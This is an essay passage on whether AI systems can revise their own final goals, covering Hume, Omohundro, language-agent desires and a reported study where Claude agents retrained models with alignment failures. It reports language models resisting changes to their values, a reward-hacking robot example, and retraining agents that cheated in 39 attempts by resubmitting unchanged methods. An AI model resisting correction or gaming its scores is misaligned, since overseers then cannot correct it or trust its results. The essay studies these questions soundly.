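Omohundro allows for some exceptions. A system very short of resources might accept payment for promoting somebody's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge, because other agents would then take its threats seriously. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change, not because it has found out that one of its final goals was bad.

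Researchers have reported some evidence that language models, too, resist changes to their values.

People protect some of their desires in the same way. Nora would refuse a pill that made her happier but stopped her caring about her daughter. Hume listed kindness to children and the love of life among the desires "originally implanted in our natures". But Nora would gladly take a pill that removed her craving to smoke. The craving often determines what she does, but she doesn't count it as a reason to smoke when she thinks about how she wants to live.

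Omohundro's agent can't be divided in this way, because the same utility function guides its actions and its judgments about what to change. If it valued both smoking and health, smoking would count for something in every decision, including whether to go on valuing it. He thinks systems will tend towards this kind of consistency, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and other agents can exploit it. A less consistent system might be more like Nora, able to use some of its desires to find fault with others.

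It isn't clear that people can do much more than this. A man who spends 20 years getting rich and then finds that he doesn't care about being rich seems to have corrected a final desire. But Hume could say that the man had wanted money because he thought it would make him happy, and that he has only corrected that belief. If we can explain all such changes this way, people never discover that a final desire is wrong either, and a machine's inability to do so wouldn't make it different from us.

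### Wrong by whose standard?

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) holds that human and machine values differ fundamentally because human values come from experience, whereas developers define an AI agent's "needs" and specify its values as constraints. But people didn't choose to love life either. And developers train a language model rather than writing down its values one by one, and it sometimes acquires tendencies they didn't intend.

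Suppose the makers of a cleaning robot reward it in training whenever its camera shows no dirt, and it learns to sweep dirt under the rug. Its goal is wrong by their standard, but the robot may have no standard of its own by which the goal is wrong. Learning what its makers had intended would give it a new true belief, but on Hume's account that belief wouldn't change its goal unless it also wanted to do what they intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, but a couple who know this and use contraception haven't made a mistake about what they want.

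The makers could instead give the robot the goal of doing what they intend. It would then sweep dirt under the rug only if it had a false belief about their intentions, and it could give this up for the same sort of reason the chess program gave up the pawn. But it would have no way to find fault with the goal itself, even if its makers wanted it to do something terrible.

A machine that could reject a bad goal on reflection might also reject a good one that its makers had given it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes systems that act in line with our values from moral agents that share them. It points out that even if we created artificial moral agents, nothing guarantees that their values would be the same as ours.

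### Desires in a text file

All this assumes that a machine can have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some already do, and that their lives may therefore go well or badly. Their examples are *language agents*, programs that add memory and planning to a language model. In a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues described in 2023, each agent stores what it observes as sentences in a file. The language model picks out the relevant sentences and uses them to make plans. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans.

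Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the file that begins "You desire that". They argue that it would count as a desire on most leading theories. On a dispositional theory, the agent desires the party because it tends to act in ways that would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. On an interpretationist theory such as Dennett's, the agent desires the party because that goal explains a long list of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. On Fodor's theory, the sentence counts as a desire because it has a meaning and helps to cause what the agent does. They acknowledge that some theories tie desire to feeling pleasure, and that on those theories a machine without conscious experience would have no desires.

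They also reply to the objection that such desires really belong to the programmers, as Davidson said of his heat-seeking missile and the people who built it. They suggest that a puppet on strings has no desires because we explain each of its movements by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. We can't explain the agent's invitations this way, because nobody decided whom it would invite next, even though somebody wrote the party into its description.

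Their case doesn't require that the agent can revise its desires. The agents in Smallville revise their plans during the day, but a goal in an agent's description could stay there permanently and still count as a desire on the theories they consider. This is a problem for step 3 of the argument from error, which says that only a state whose holder can recognise and correct its mistakes is a belief or a desire. Helton defends a similar claim about belief, starting from the obligation to revise a belief when the evidence is against it. If Hume is right, there is no such obligation for final desires, because evidence can't count against them. A defender of step 3 would do better to adopt the guise of the good and argue that we ought to give up desires for what isn't good, and must therefore be able to.

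Revisability could also matter indirectly. If having desires means acting in ways that would satisfy them if one's beliefs were true, then anything without beliefs has no desires. If beliefs must be revisable, an agent that couldn't revise any of its apparent beliefs would have no beliefs, and therefore no desires. But language agents add new observations to their files and change their plans accordingly, so they have at least some of the ability that Helton requires.

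Such an agent might be able to disown one of its desires. The agents in Smallville sometimes use the language model to draw general conclusions about their own values. If an agent's file recorded both a desire for a cigarette and a wish not to have that desire, and the agent therefore planned a route that avoided the tobacconist, its desires would be arranged like Nora's. A sceptic could say that the agent still doesn't care which desire it acts on, but would have to explain what caring involves beyond making such plans and keeping to them.

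Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss compulsive desires, using the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it becomes disposed to perform it by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. A drug addict's disposition to take the drug wouldn't count, because the drug has interfered with the normal process. This lets us call some of an agent's dispositions defective, but it takes the basic goals for granted.

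They are less confident about language models that aren't part of a larger agent, because it isn't clear that these models have stable enough desires to count as agents.

### One model retraining another

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether language models could "help align themselves", which sounds like machines correcting their own desires. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide evidence on how far this has come in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to retrain smaller models that showed one of ten alignment failures, such as deception, seeking power, or complying with disguised harmful requests.

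Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own, and trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on several tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a perfect score of 1 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these scores across tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

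The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement, for sycophancy, to 96%, for *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not seen. The agents did better than experienced human researchers on the seven failures for which the humans had also suggested methods, but each human had only one attempt at an idea, while the agents' result was the best of about 150.

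In these experiments, one model corrected another. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comes closer to models improving their own successors, but one model still worked out how to change another.

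Self-correction would take more than a model retraining a copy of itself. The researchers chose the ten failures and the tests, the agents looked for whatever raised the scores, and the retrained models had no part in deciding that anything was wrong with them. If Nora checks into a clinic because she wants to be rid of her craving, she is correcting herself, even though doctors treat her. But somebody else has corrected her if a court sends her there and the treatment succeeds, at least until she comes to agree with the court.

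It is also unclear how many of the ten failures involve desires. A model may make claims its source doesn't support without having a bad desire. A model that stops seeking power in the tests may have lost a goal, or may only have learned not to act on it in similar situations. Chen and colleagues note that their tests only approximate how a model would behave in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

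The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by the agents that did the retraining. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is a mild form of reward hacking, one of the failures the agents were meant to reduce in other models. The researchers excluded these attempts, but an agent left to judge its own work might have kept them.

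A machine that set its own standard would also have difficulty getting an independent opinion on it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data or training may make more closely related mistakes than human researchers do. Nora can ask a friend who has never smoked, but if a model asked a copy of itself whether one of its goals was bad, the copy would probably have the same goal and the same reasons for approving of it.
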